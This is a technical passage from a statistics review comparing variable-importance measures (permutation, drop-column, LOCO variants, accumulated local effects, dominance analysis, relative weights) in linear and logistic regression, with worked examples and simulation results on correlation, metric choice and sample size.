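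The protection requires good replacements. Suppose the analyst's model for predicting x1 from x2 has a slope of 0.5 instead of 0.9. Its residuals then have a variance of 0.35 instead of 0.19, and the conditional score of x1 rises from 1.52 to 2.80. If the main model is correct, however, x2 still scores zero, because the model does not use it. A null predictor's score goes to zero if either the main model or the model that generates the replacements is right, a property that Reyero Lobo and colleagues call double robustness.

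Drop-column importance needs no replacement values, but it compares two models that each have their own fitting errors. In a simulation with 5,000 observations of ten predictors, Reyero Lobo and colleagues found that drop-column scores were similar on average to those from the replacement method but varied more. They also added an artificial null predictor to the bike rental data, correlated at 0.9 with a combination of the real predictors, and its drop-column score was often not zero.

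### Testing for a score of zero

Testing whether an importance score differs from zero is difficult because the estimate behaves differently when the true score is zero. The error of a good estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n when the true score is positive, but in proportion to 1/n when it is zero, and in that case the estimate no longer follows a normal distribution. Verdinelli and Wasserman know of no confidence interval with the right width in both cases, so they widen the usual interval on each side by the standard deviation of the response divided by √n. In the three-predictor example with 100 observations, this adds 0.24 on each side, a third of x1's drop-column score.

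Another option is to fit the full and reduced models on separate parts of the data, which restores the normal distribution. According to Reyero Lobo and colleagues, this also increases the variance so much that the test yields far fewer discoveries.

Newer tests avoid the normal approximation. The holdout randomization test (Tansey and colleagues, 2022) computes the model's error on held-out data, replaces x_j many times with plausible draws, and counts how often the error is as low as or lower than with the real values. For a null predictor, the real values are one more draw, so the false positive rate is correct at any sample size if the draws come from the right distribution. Reyero Lobo and colleagues also describe Semi-knockoffs, a 2026 method that compares replacements generated from the predictors alone with replacements that also use the response. It controls the false positive rate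 and the share of false discoveries in finite samples.

### Normalised LOCO

Conditional permutation leaves x1 ranked below x3, as drop-column importance does. Normalised LOCO, the modified drop-column score by Verdinelli and Wasserman, puts x1 back in front:

normalised LOCO = drop-column importance / average variance of x_j given the other predictors

In a linear model, this is b_j². In the three-predictor example, x1 scores 0.76/0.19 = 4, x2 scores 0 and x3 scores 1.

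Like any raw coefficient, the result depends on units, so the ranking means little unless the analyst standardises the predictors first.

The division also magnifies any error in the drop-column score, by a factor of 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9 and 50 at 0.99. Random forests add further bias. Verdinelli and Wasserman simulated a linear response with 21 equally correlated predictors, and the forest's estimate for a predictor with a coefficient of 5 fell further below the true value as the correlation increased. To address this, they fit a linear regression first and train the forest on its residuals.

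Like drop-column importance, normalised LOCO avoids the bias that sparse data cause.

### Decorrelated LOCO

Dividing by the remaining variance removes the effect of correlation only for straight-line effects. Decorrelated LOCO asks what the drop-column score would be if x_j were independent of the other predictors and the response still depended on them in the same way. Write m(w, z) for the true regression function, where w is the value of x_j and z the values of the others, and draw w and z independently. Then:

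decorrelated LOCO = average of [m(w, z) − m₀(z)]² / Var(x_j)

Here m₀(z) is the average of m(w, z) over all values of w. In a linear model, the difference in brackets is b_j times the deviation of w from its mean, so the score is again b_j².

Verdinelli and Wasserman list another measure, the average squared difference between m(w₁, z) and m(w₂, z) for two independent draws of w, divided by twice the variance of x_j. It equals decorrelated LOCO, though they present it as an alternative. The average squared difference between two independent draws of a quantity is always twice its variance. This form shows how close decorrelated LOCO is to ordinary permutation importance. In an additive model, it is permutation importance divided by 2·Var(x_j).

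It is therefore also biased where data are sparse. Verdinelli and Wasserman demonstrate this with a response equal to 5w plus noise and a second predictor equal to 3w² plus noise. When w is 2, the second predictor is around 12, but the formula also needs predictions for w = 2 with the second predictor near zero, where there are no data. The estimates were far below the true value of 25. Normalised LOCO does well here because w² does not determine the sign of w, so the second predictor cannot replace w.

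Decorrelated LOCO is also more sensitive than the drop-column score to errors in the fitted model. Its bias is proportional to the model's error, whereas the drop-column score's bias is proportional to the square of that error. Correcting this bias requires an estimate of the predictors' joint density, which is least reliable when correlation is strong. Verdinelli and Wasserman therefore recommend normalised LOCO.

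### Accumulated local effects

*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (December 2025) tries to ignore correlation without leaving the data. It divides the range of x_j into short intervals with equal numbers of observations. For each observation, it moves x_j from one end of its interval to the other, keeps the other predictors fixed, and records the change in the prediction. It averages these changes within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right, which gives a curve A(x_j). The importance is the variance of that curve:

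accumulated-local-effects importance = Var(A(x_j))

In a linear model, the curve is a straight line with slope b_j, so the score is b_j²·Var(x_j). The scores in the three-predictor example are 4, 0 and 1, half the ordinary permutation scores. In any additive model, the score is the variance of the predictor's own curve. The method does not require refitting the model.

The formulas give different results for curves and interactions. The table shows population scores of x1 for two noise-free parts of a response, when x1 and x2 are jointly normal with variance 1:

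| Correlation between x1 and x2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Effect x1²** | | | |
| Drop-column importance | 2 | 1.88 | 0.69 |
| Normalised LOCO | 2 | 2.50 | 3.62 |
| Decorrelated LOCO | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Accumulated local effects | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Effect x1·x2** | | | |
| Drop-column importance | 1 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Normalised LOCO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Decorrelated LOCO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0 | 0.13 | 0.41 |

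Normalised LOCO overcorrects for the parabola, because collinearity masks less of a parabolic effect than of a linear one. The accumulated curve misses the interaction when the predictors are independent, because the slopes for positive and negative x2 cancel, but captures part of it when the predictors are correlated. The paper's path version is meant to include interactions. It accumulates changes separately along many paths through the data instead of averaging them first, then takes the variance over the whole collection of curves.

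Short moves greatly reduce the sparse-data problem, but they don't remove it if the predictors are nearly identical. At a correlation of 0.999, x1 varies by only 0.04 around its predicted value, so an interval of width 0.2 takes the model outside the data. Narrower intervals contain fewer observations.

The fitted model's mistakes also carry over to the method's scores. In Ewald and colleagues' regression, each of the two useless near copies would score 0.13. The paper accepts this because its aim is to describe a given model, and it treats a bad model as a separate problem.

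### Two sets of principles

Verdinelli and Wasserman state three axioms for an importance score:

- It is zero exactly when the true regression function does not depend on the predictor.
- It does not depend on how the predictor is related to the other predictors.
- It equals b_j² in a linear model.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose only one axiom, which they call the minimal axiom. It says that a predictor's importance score should be zero exactly when the predictor adds no information about the response given the other predictors.

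The two positions assign zero importance to the same predictors whenever the noise is independent of the predictors. They differ when a predictor affects only the spread of the response. Such a predictor adds information without changing the average response, so every score based on squared error misses it. Reyero Lobo and colleagues acknowledge this exception but assume it does not occur, arguing that ordinary predictive models cannot detect such effects either.

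The disagreement is about the size of the nonzero scores. Verdinelli and Wasserman call a regression coefficient a "clear, unambiguous measure" of importance, although they concede that the point is debatable. But an analyst cannot use a coefficient to find the loss from no longer measuring x1, which is 0.76, not 4.

A target that doesn't depend on the correlation between predictors can still be hard to estimate. With 100 observations and a correlation of 0.99 between x1 and x2, the coefficient of x1 has a standard error of 0.71. Estimates of 1.3 and 2.7 are then both unremarkable, but squaring them gives 1.7 and 7.3. If the predictors are exact copies, Verdinelli and Wasserman consider it more honest to report that the importance cannot be estimated than to report a drop-column score of zero. That is reasonable if the user sees the confidence interval, but most rankings omit it.

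Normalised LOCO, which they recommend, also violates the second of their three axioms, as the parabola shows. They find the measure that satisfies all three too biased to use.

The minimal axiom, by contrast, is too weak to settle a dispute about ranking, because giving every useful predictor a score of 1 would satisfy it. It is useful for ruling out measures such as marginal association and the Shapley share, which both fail because they give x2 a positive score.

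### Whether ordinary permutation finds null predictors

Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that ordinary permutation importance satisfies the minimal axiom, although Ewald and colleagues had concluded that this measure is unsuitable for finding out whether a predictor adds information given the others. Ewald and colleagues reasoned that no score can reveal both marginal association and added information, since a predictor can have either without the other. Because permutation importance relates to marginal association, they concluded that it cannot reveal added information.

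The second step is the weak one because Ewald and colleagues establish the link in both directions only for predictors that are independent of the others, both overall and among observations with the same response. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, a predictor without marginal association also adds no information beyond the other predictors, so the first result doesn't establish whether the score measures marginal association or added information. Correlated predictors can distinguish the two. In the three-predictor example, x2 has a marginal association of 3.24 but a permutation importance of 0. In the coin-toss example, each toss has no marginal association but a positive permutation importance.

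The simulation in the guide by Ewald and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Its response is c + w + c·w plus noise, where w is independent and c is a noisy copy of another predictor, s. The remaining two predictors are the useless near copies. Both c and w add information given the other predictors. The guide states that only w does, but s does not fully determine c. If the stated noise levels are standard deviations, which the reported test error of 0.0103 supports, removing c would raise the best possible mean squared error from 0.01 to 0.03. The score for c looks like zero in a plot only because removing w increases the error about 100 times as much. With a random forest, ordinary permutation flagged c and w, exactly the predictors that add information, and did not flag s, although s has a strong marginal association with the response.

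So the population argument holds, at least where shuffled combinations of values can occur and the regression function is defined for them. Getting close to the population result can take a very large sample, though. Reyero Lobo and colleagues dismiss the useless pair with coefficients of 0.36 and −0.36 as a case of perfect correlation, which their assumptions exclude. But the second predictor is a copy of the first with noise of 0.001, so the coefficients are well defined. With the simulation's 7,000 training observations, the coefficients have a standard error of about 1.2. Reducing it to 0.01 would take around 100 million observations.

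Even with moderate correlation, a score that goes to zero does not guarantee a valid test. Chamma and colleagues show that adding test data does not remove a null predictor's permutation score if the training data are fixed. Suppose an analyst fits least squares to half the data in the three-predictor example and tests x2 on the other half with a single shuffle. If the coefficients of x1 and x2 have errors e1 and e2, the expected score of x2 is −1.8·e1·e2. The errors usually have opposite signs, so the score is usually positive, and it averages 8.5/n for n training observations.

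That average goes to zero, as Reyero Lobo and colleagues say, but the score's standard error also shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the ratio of the score to its standard error does not fall as the sample grows. A one-sided test at the 5% level would flag x2 about a third of the time at any large sample size, which is consistent with the failure of ordinary permutation at 10,000 observations. An analyst who wants to know whether a predictor adds anything should therefore first check how well the replacement values follow the other predictors, then test the conditional score.

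## Importance in logistic regression

Many of the earlier rankings carry over to logistic regression, with three main differences. A predictor's coefficient depends on which other predictors are in the model, even if they are independent of that predictor. Permutation importance depends on the correlation between predictors, even if the model is exactly right. The choice of error measure can reverse a ranking.

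### Log-odds and log loss

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4. Logistic regression sets the logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds or η, equal to the weighted sum of the predictors:

η = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The probability is then 1/(1 + e^−η). With a coefficient of 1, raising the predictor by one unit multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. The effect on the probability depends on its starting value. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but one of 95% only to 98%. *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* describes this as realistic, because an outcome that is nearly certain leaves little room for change.

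Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. A prediction of 90% costs 0.11 if the event happens and 2.3 if it does not. Always predicting 50% costs 0.69. If y is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise, the cost of one prediction is:

log loss = log(1 + e^η) − yη

The model is equivalent to one in which the event happens when a hidden score, equal to η plus random noise, is above zero. The noise has a fixed variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. In linear regression, by contrast, the residual variance falls when a useful predictor enters the model.

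### Why coefficients shrink when a predictor is left out

In an example from *Covariate Adjustment in Bayesian Adaptive Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022), a treatment is randomly assigned to patients in two equally large groups. The treatment multiplies the odds of the outcome by 5 in both groups, raising the probability from 50% to 83% in one and from 91% to 98% in the other. The average probability across the groups rises from 70.5% to 90.7%, which multiplies the odds by only 4.1. Leaving group membership out of the logistic model therefore changes the treatment's coefficient even though group membership is unrelated to treatment, an effect called non-collapsibility.

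The hidden score gives a quick estimate of the size of the change. Suppose the log-odds are x1 + x2, where the predictors are independent and normal with variance 1. If the analyst drops x2, it becomes part of the noise, whose variance rises from 3.29 to 4.29. Logistic regression still assumes a variance of 3.29, so it rescales the hidden score, which multiplies the coefficient of x1 by √(3.29/4.29) = 0.88. *Omitting continuous covariates in binary regression models* (Gasparin, Scarpa and Stanghellini, 2023) derives the same factor.

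*Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials* (Matthews and Badi, 2014) gives a slightly closer approximation by replacing the S-shaped logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve, evaluated at 0.588η. The noise is then normal with variance 1/0.588² = 2.89, and adding a normal predictor to it gives noise that is still exactly normal, with variance 3.89. The factor becomes √(2.89/3.89) = 0.86. Numerical integration without either approximation gives 0.84.

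Their general result also covers correlated predictors. If x1 and x2 have variance 1 and correlation c, dropping x2 changes the coefficient of x1 to approximately:

(b₁ + b₂c) / √(1 + 0.346·b₂²·(1 − c²))

The numerator is the coefficient that linear regression would give. The denominator is specific to logistic regression and depends only on the part of x2 that x1 cannot predict. Matthews and Badi checked the approximation on two million simulated observations. When they omitted a predictor with a coefficient of 2, the treatment coefficient fell from 0.5 to 0.347, and the formula gives 0.350.

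Omitting a predictor that is independent of the others shrinks all the remaining coefficients by about the same factor, so their ranking within the model does not change. But analysts cannot compare raw coefficients between models with different predictors. Schuster, Twisk and colleagues (2021), in *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression*, criticise a common rule that treats a change of more than 10% in a coefficient as a sign that the added predictor overlaps with the original one. In the example above, adding x2 raises the coefficient of x1 from 0.84 to 1, although the two are independent. Across 1,372 simulated conditions, Schuster and colleagues found that the change could overstate or understate the bias from such overlap.

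Non-collapsibility also affects the z-statistic, the logistic counterpart of the t-statistic. *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024) describes how adding a predictor makes the estimate of another coefficient less precise but can make its test more powerful. Suppose x1 has a small effect and the analyst adds an independent x2 with a coefficient of 1. The standard error of x1's coefficient rises by about 10%, but the coefficient rises by 21%, so the z-statistic also rises by about 10%.

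### Permutation importance under log loss

Shuffling x_j changes the log-odds from η to η′. The change in the average log loss has two parts. The term −yη contributes b_j times the covariance between y and x_j, because shuffling removes that covariance. The rest comes from the other term:

permutation importance = b_j·Cov(y, x_j) + average of log(1 + e^η′) − average of log(1 + e^η)

If x_j is independent of the other predictors, η and η′ have the same distribution and the last two terms cancel. If the predictors are also normal and the model is correct, the score equals b_j²·Var(x_j) times the average of p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. Permutation importance then ranks predictors by their squared standardised coefficients, as in least squares.

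Correlation changes this. For two normal predictors with variance 1 and coefficients of 1, numerical integration of the formula gives:

| Correlation between x1 and x2 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance of each, log loss | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Permutation importance of each, least squares | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Shuffling x1 changes the log-odds by the same typical amount in every column, but a change of a given size increases the loss more when the true probability is near 50%. At a correlation of 0.9, the two predictors' effects reinforce each other and push many probabilities close to 0 or 1, so shuffling increases the loss less. At −0.9, the effects nearly cancel and most probabilities stay near 50%, so shuffling increases the loss more.

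The correlation can also break a tie. Suppose the log-odds are x1 + x2 + x3, with x3 independent of the other two:

| Correlation between x1 and x2 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| x3 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

All three coefficients are 1, but x3 ranks first whenever x1 and x2 are correlated, whether positively or negatively. A positive correlation raises x1's covariance with y and lowers the rest of the formula. These changes cancel exactly in least squares, but under log loss the decrease is slightly larger. A negative correlation lowers the covariance and raises the rest of the formula, and under log loss the decrease is again larger. The gap is under 10% here, so the squared coefficients still rank the predictors well unless two are close in importance.

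A logistic version of the three-predictor example, with log-odds of 2x1 + 0x2 + 1x3 and the same correlations, shows how much of the linear ranking survives. The scores come from numerical integration, and each smaller model is the best-fitting logistic regression:

| Population value, log loss | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction when the predictor is alone in the model | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
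| Permutation importance | 0.56 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Drop-column importance | 0.050 | 0 | 0.065 |

Each measure ranks the predictors in the same order as in the linear model. x3 reduces log loss by 0.04 alone but by 0.065 when it enters last. In logistic regression, unlike linear regression, the order of entry matters even when the predictors are uncorrelated.

*Variable importance measures in regression and classification methods* (Weissteiner, 2018) compares permutation importance with z-statistics on 1,000 simulated observations. Among the 12 predictors, four had pairwise correlations of 0.9 and coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0, and four independent ones had coefficients of −5, −5, −2 and 0. Permutation importance, measured by the loss of accuracy, ranked the predictors almost in order of the size of their estimated coefficients. The z-statistics ranked the independent predictor with a coefficient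 of −2 above both correlated predictors with a coefficient of 5. The linear drop-column formula gives the same order, with scores of 4 for the independent predictor and 3.3 for each of the two correlated ones.

### The choice of metric

*LxCIM* (2025) groups measures of yes-or-no predictions by whether they evaluate predicted categories, ranks or probabilities. Accuracy, the share of correct classifications, uses only the predicted category, usually with a cutoff at 50%. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) uses only ranks. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the event gets a higher score than one without it. Log loss and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the probabilities, use the probabilities themselves.

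A useful predictor can have zero permutation importance when importance is measured by accuracy. Suppose the log-odds are 2x1 + x2, where each predictor is independently +1 or −1 with equal chance. The possible log-odds are 3, 1, −1 and −3, so the sign of x1 alone determines the classification. Shuffling x2 changes some probabilities from 95% to 73% or the reverse, but none crosses 50%. Accuracy therefore stays at 84%, although log loss rises by 0.11 and the AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.84. When the outcome is rare, the model may never predict a probability above 50%, so every predictor can have zero importance by accuracy.

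The metric can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the log-odds are 0.5A + 5B, where A is +1 or −1 with equal chance and B is 1 for 5% of people and 0 for the rest, independently of A. B could be a rare diagnosis that makes the outcome almost certain. Shuffling each predictor in the correct model gives:

| Loss of performance | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.058 | 0.117 |
| Squared error of the probabilities | 0.028 | 0.024 |
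| Accuracy | 0.116 | 0.029 |
| AUC | 0.111 | 0.052 |

Log loss ranks B first, while the other three measures rank A first. B matters a great deal for a few people, whereas A matters slightly for almost everyone. Shuffling B gives some people without the diagnosis a predicted probability of about 99%, although their true probability is 38% or 62%. Log loss penalises such confident errors heavily. The squared error of a single prediction cannot exceed 1, and the AUC does not depend on how confident a prediction is.

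Applied work uses all of these metrics, so two published rankings may differ only because of the metric chosen. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) measures importance by 1 − AUC, which rose from 0.25 to over 0.28 when the researchers shuffled the most important predictor, an external risk score. *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical data, ranked whole models rather than predictors, and switching from AUC to log loss changed the best model on 28 of 48 datasets.

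Log loss is a sensible default for describing a logistic regression because the fitting procedure minimises it. If people will act on the model's classifications at a fixed cutoff, a score based on the classifications at that cutoff is more relevant.

### Pseudo-R-squared

Variance decompositions need a version of R-squared for yes-or-no responses. Thomas, Zhu and colleagues (2008), in *On Measuring the Relative Importance of Explanatory Variables in a Logistic Regression*, review several, which statisticians call pseudo-R-squared:

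- McFadden's measure is the share of log loss that the model removes, compared with always predicting the overall frequency of the event.
- Cox and Snell's measure is 1 − e^(−2d), where d is the reduction in log loss. It cannot reach 1, so Nagelkerke's version divides it by its maximum.
- Efron's measure is based on the squared error of the probabilities.
- McKelvey and Zavoina's measure is the variance of the log-odds divided by that variance plus 3.29, which makes it the R-squared of the hidden score.

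Pseudo-R² measures can differ widely for the same model. On 50,000 simulated observations, Thomas and colleagues got 0.49 from McFadden's measure, 0.55 from Efron's and 0.74 from McKelvey and Zavoina's. Their own measure, based on weighted least squares, gave 0.19. It therefore means little to say that a predictor "explains 10%" of a yes-or-no response without naming the measure.

### Dominance analysis

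Azen and Traxel (2009), in *Using Dominance Analysis to Determine Predictor Importance in Logistic Regression*, extended dominance analysis by replacing R-squared with a pseudo-R-squared. Soares (2025), in *Exploring predictors’ importance in binomial logistic regressions*, applies their method to the presence of a bird species at 1,678 points on a tropical island. Six predictors together give a McFadden measure of 0.336:

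| Gain in McFadden's measure | Remoteness | Land use | Distance to coast | Altitude | Rainfall | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entered first | 0.274 | 0.156 | 0.125 | 0.074 | 0.069 | 0.038 |
| Average (general dominance) | 0.122 | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.042 | 0.058 | 0.012 |
| Entered last | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.023 | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.002 |

Remoteness has twice the average gain of any other predictor but ranks fourth when entered last. Land use falls from second place to last place because the other predictors contain almost all of its information. Rainfall rises from fifth place to first. It adds 0.157 to a model that contains only altitude, more than twice what it explains alone.

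The last row shows drop-column importance on the training data, as a share of the log loss without predictors. It ranks the six predictors in the same order as their z-statistics. This is because the rise in log loss from dropping a predictor, multiplied by twice the number of observations, is the likelihood-ratio statistic, which is close to the squared z-statistic in large samples. For distance to coast, the likelihood-ratio statistic is 12.3 and the squared z-statistic is 11.4.

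The software that Soares uses offers four pseudo-R-squared measures: McFadden's, Cox and Snell's, Nagelkerke's and Estrella's. All four increase whenever log loss falls, so they always rank two predictors the same way when each is added to a given model. Complete dominance depends only on such comparisons, so it is the same under all four. The averages can differ because the relative sizes of the gains depend on the measure. Complete dominance is therefore the more robust finding where it exists. In the bird data, remoteness completely dominates land use and slope but none of the other three predictors.

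### Relative weights and Pratt-type shares

Tonidandel and LeBreton extended relative weights to logistic regression in *Determining the Relative Importance of Predictors in Logistic Regression* (2010). Their method uses the same uncorrelated stand-ins for the predictors as the linear method, but finds their importance with a logistic regression. Standardising its coefficients requires the standard deviation of the response's log-odds. Because the log-odds of an observed 0 or 1 are infinite, the method estimates this standard deviation by dividing the standard deviation of the predicted log-odds by the correlation between the response and the predicted probabilities.

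Logistic relative weights also give credit to null predictors. In Weissteiner's simulation, a null predictor that correlated at −0.9 with the strongest predictor ranked second of the 12, above predictors with coefficients of 5. Two null predictors that correlated at 0.99 with each other, but not with any useful predictor, received almost no weight.

*Comparison of two measures of relative importance of predictors in logistic regression* (Das, Afroz and colleagues, 2025) compares relative weights with dominance analysis on 100 datasets simulated under the same conditions. The average total R-squared was 0.1330 for dominance analysis and 0.1311 for relative weights, and the ranges of the individual weights were similar. The paper also analyses survey data on whether mothers in Bangladesh attended enough antenatal visits. There, the differences between the two methods' weights were negligible,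 and only wealth and media exposure changed rank.

This supports using relative weights as a faster substitute for dominance analysis in similar data. Repeating one set of conditions 100 times shows how much the results vary by chance, but not how the two methods would compare as correlation increases. Even when their totals are close, the methods may divide the total differently among correlated predictors.

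Thomas and colleagues instead adapt the Hoffman–Pratt product to the log-odds:

share of x_j = b_j·Cov(x_j, η) / Var(η)

The logistic three-predictor example gives 80%, 0% and 20%, the same proportions as in the linear version.

Thomas and colleagues tested this formula and a version based on weighted least squares on data from 202 Canadian firms, 95 of which had issued shares with restricted voting rights. The predictors were three measures of corporate governance. In a large simulated dataset modelled on these firms, the two versions agreed almost exactly, giving the strongest predictor an importance of about 68%. In the real data, the figures for that predictor were 67% and 50%. They chose the unweighted version because it seemed more stable in small samples, but one real dataset is weak evidence of this, and they call for a larger simulation.

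### Curved effects on the log-odds

Logistic regression models the probability as a curve, but it is linear on the log-odds scale, so it can miss a U-shaped risk, such as one that is high for people with either very low or very high body weight. Suppose the log-odds are x1² − 1, where x1 is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. As in linear regression, the best straight line is flat, so every importance score from that model is zero in the population. With x1² added as a column, x1 has a permutation importance of 0.28 under log loss, compared with 0.21 for a linear effect with a coefficient of 1. The formula for permutation importance still works for curves if the predictor's whole curve replaces b_j·x_j.

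Omitting a predictor can also make the log-odds curved. Gasparin and colleagues show that the log-odds stay approximately linear if the omitted predictor is normal and does not interact with the others, but become curved if it does interact. For example, suppose the log-odds are x1·x2, where both predictors are standard normal with a correlation of 0.5. For a given x1, the average log-odds are 0.5x1². An analyst who has not measured x2 will therefore find a U-shaped relationship between x1 and risk, although the log-odds are linear in x1 at any fixed value of x2.

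### Separating suppressors from direct predictors

Perišić and Sever (2025), in *CCR-Logistic Based Variable Importance Visualization*, propose a way to find suppressor variables in logistic models. They compare each predictor's standardised coefficient in a single-predictor model with its standardised coefficient in a model built from several weighted sums of all the predictors. The first coefficient captures the predictor's direct effect, and the second also captures suppression. They demonstrate the method on tourism data.

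In the three-predictor example, x2 is a suppressor, with a coefficient of −1.8 in the full model and zero when it is the only predictor. The null predictor has a coefficient of 0 in the full model and 1.39 alone. Of these two predictors, permutation importance would detect only the suppressor and marginal association only the null predictor, so comparing each predictor's two coefficients is more informative than either score.

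Non-collapsibility complicates the comparison, because coefficients tend to grow as useful predictors are added to the model. In the version where x2 has a coefficient of 0, the coefficient of x3 rises from 0.61 when x3 is the only predictor to 1 in the full model. This increase could look like partial suppression, although x3 is independent of the other predictors. Dividing each coefficient by the standard deviation of the hidden score, as estimated by the same model, removes most of the difference, giving 0.32 for x3 alone and 0.35 in the full model. Standardising only the predictors would leave the difference unchanged.

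## Sample size, number of predictors and noise

Most of the tables so far give population values. A score from a sample also contains estimation error, so an analyst who has chosen the right measure can still rank the predictors incorrectly. Correlation between predictors, noise and a large number of predictors all increase this error.

### How often the order is wrong

Suppose two predictors with variance 1 have a correlation of 0.95, and y = 1.0x1 + 0.8x2 + noise, where the noise also has variance 1. In the population, x1 ranks first by every measure. Its permutation importance is 2, compared with 1.28 for x2.

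With n observations, least squares estimates the difference between the two coefficients with this variance:

variance of the estimated difference = 2 × noise variance / [n × (1 − correlation)]

Here the variance is 40/n. With 100 observations, the standard deviation is 0.63, about three times the true difference of 0.2, so x2 often gets the larger coefficient:

| Correlation between x1 and x2 | 0 | 0.95 |
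|---|---|---|
| Wrong order with 100 observations | 8% | 38% |
| Wrong order with 1,000 observations | under 0.001% | 16% |
| Observations needed to be wrong only 5% of the time | 135 | 2,700 |

With 100 observations, the t-statistics for the separate coefficients are typically around 3.1 and 2.5, so both predictors look clearly useful, but the analyst still knows little about which matters more. Testing the order requires the standard error of the difference between the coefficients, which ordinary regression output omits. Combining the two printed standard errors as if the estimates were independent gives 0.45 instead of 0.63, because this ignores that the errors in the two coefficients tend to have opposite signs.

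In a linear regression with only two predictors, changing the measure does not make the ranking more stable. In any given sample, the squared correlations with y, the squared standardised coefficients, the drop-column scores and the Shapley shares all rank the same predictor first when computed on the training data. With more predictors, some measures are more stable than others, as Grömping found for the Shapley share and PMVD.

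### Positive scores for null predictors

Estimation error also adds a systematic bias to permutation importance. For a null predictor in a least-squares model, the average score on new data is approximately:

average score = 2 × noise variance × (VIF − 1) / n

If the predictor has correlation r with one other predictor and the noise has variance 1, this equals 2r²/((1 − r²)n). For x2 in the three-predictor example, the formula gives 8.5/n, the same as the earlier calculation, or 0.085 with 100 observations.

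Held-out data remove only a small part of this bias. The average score of x2 would be 2 × VIF/n, or 0.105, on the training data, and it is still 0.085 on held-out data. That is about the population score of an independent predictor with a coefficient of 0.2, so a null predictor can easily rank above a weak but real one. The score of x1 is also 0.085 too high on average, but this is small compared with its population value of 8.

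Drop-column importance does not have this bias. On new data, the average score of x2 is about −0.01, because the model without x2 has one fewer coefficient to estimate. For random forests, Hooker and colleagues found that more data corrected the inflated ranks of correlated predictors only when the correlation was weak.

### Small-sample bias in drop-column scores

Drop-column scores of useful predictors have an upward bias of their own. Bladen and colleagues found it in their simulations of linear regression, where it was largest with few observations and many predictors. They propose multiplying the population value of the square-root score by √(n/(n − p)), where p is the number of predictors:

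| Correction factor | 20 observations | 63 | 200 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 predictors | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 12 predictors | 1.58 | 1.11 | 1.03 | 1.00 |

With 12 predictors and 20 observations, the score without the square root is about 2.5 times too high. Permutation scores were slightly too low, and the proposed factor is (n − 1)/n, or 0.95 for 20 observations. After both corrections, no bias was visible in the plots.

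Bladen and colleagues took the first factor from classical regression, but a short calculation supports it. With n observations and p normal predictors, the average error of a least-squares model on new data is the noise variance times (n − 1)/(n − p − 1). When they shuffle a training column and refit the model, the predictor's unique contribution becomes extra noise, so the error rises by the population drop-column score times the same factor. For 12 predictors and 20 observations, the square root of this factor is 1.65, close to their 1.58.

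The factor is the same for every predictor in a model, so the bias does not change their ranking, but it does affect comparisons of scores between studies with different sample sizes. Bladen and colleagues warn that the corrections may not apply to strongly penalised models or to data with very many predictors.

When the simulations were repeated with random forests, drop-column scores were lower than the linear formula predicts under weak collinearity and higher under strong collinearity. The fit improved with more observations.

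### Logistic regression with many predictors

In linear regression, having many predictors makes the estimated coefficients less precise but leaves them correct on average. In logistic regression, it also makes them too large in magnitude. Sur and Candès (2018) demonstrated this in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression* with 4,000 observations of 800 independent predictors, where the true log-odds had a variance of 5. The estimated coefficients were on average 1.5 times the true ones. With 400 predictors, the factor was still 1.17, even though this meets the common rule of thumb of ten observations per predictor.

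Overfitting can make the coefficients of a logistic model too large. With many predictors, some weighted sum of them can separate the events from the non-events better in the sample than in the population. Larger coefficients then reduce the log loss on the training data by pushing the predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1. If a weighted sum separates the two groups perfectly, the best coefficients are infinite and can't be used to rank the predictors. In large samples of normally distributed predictors, whether perfect separation occurs depends only on the ratio of predictors to observations and the variance of the log-odds.

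The factor of 1.5 is the same for all predictors, so it changes the sizes of the scores but not their average order. With independent predictors, permutation importance under log loss is proportional to the estimated coefficient, so on held-out data this importance is also 1.5 times as large as in the correct model.

The coefficients also vary more than classical theory predicts, which makes their order less reliable. In the same setting, Sur and Candès found a standard deviation of 4.75 for the coefficient of a null predictor, compared with 2.66 under the classical formula. Part of the difference comes from the common inflation factor, and dividing by it reduces the standard deviation to 3.17. For two independent predictors with variance 1 and true coefficients of 0.15 and 0.10, the estimates are in the wrong order 24% of the time, compared with 20% under the classical formula. High dimension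 therefore distorts the sizes of the coefficients much more than their order in this setting.

It also makes null predictors look significant. The usual likelihood-ratio test gave null predictors a p-value below 5% in 10.8% of cases and below 1% in 3.3% of cases. An analyst who ranks only the significant predictors will therefore include too many null ones.

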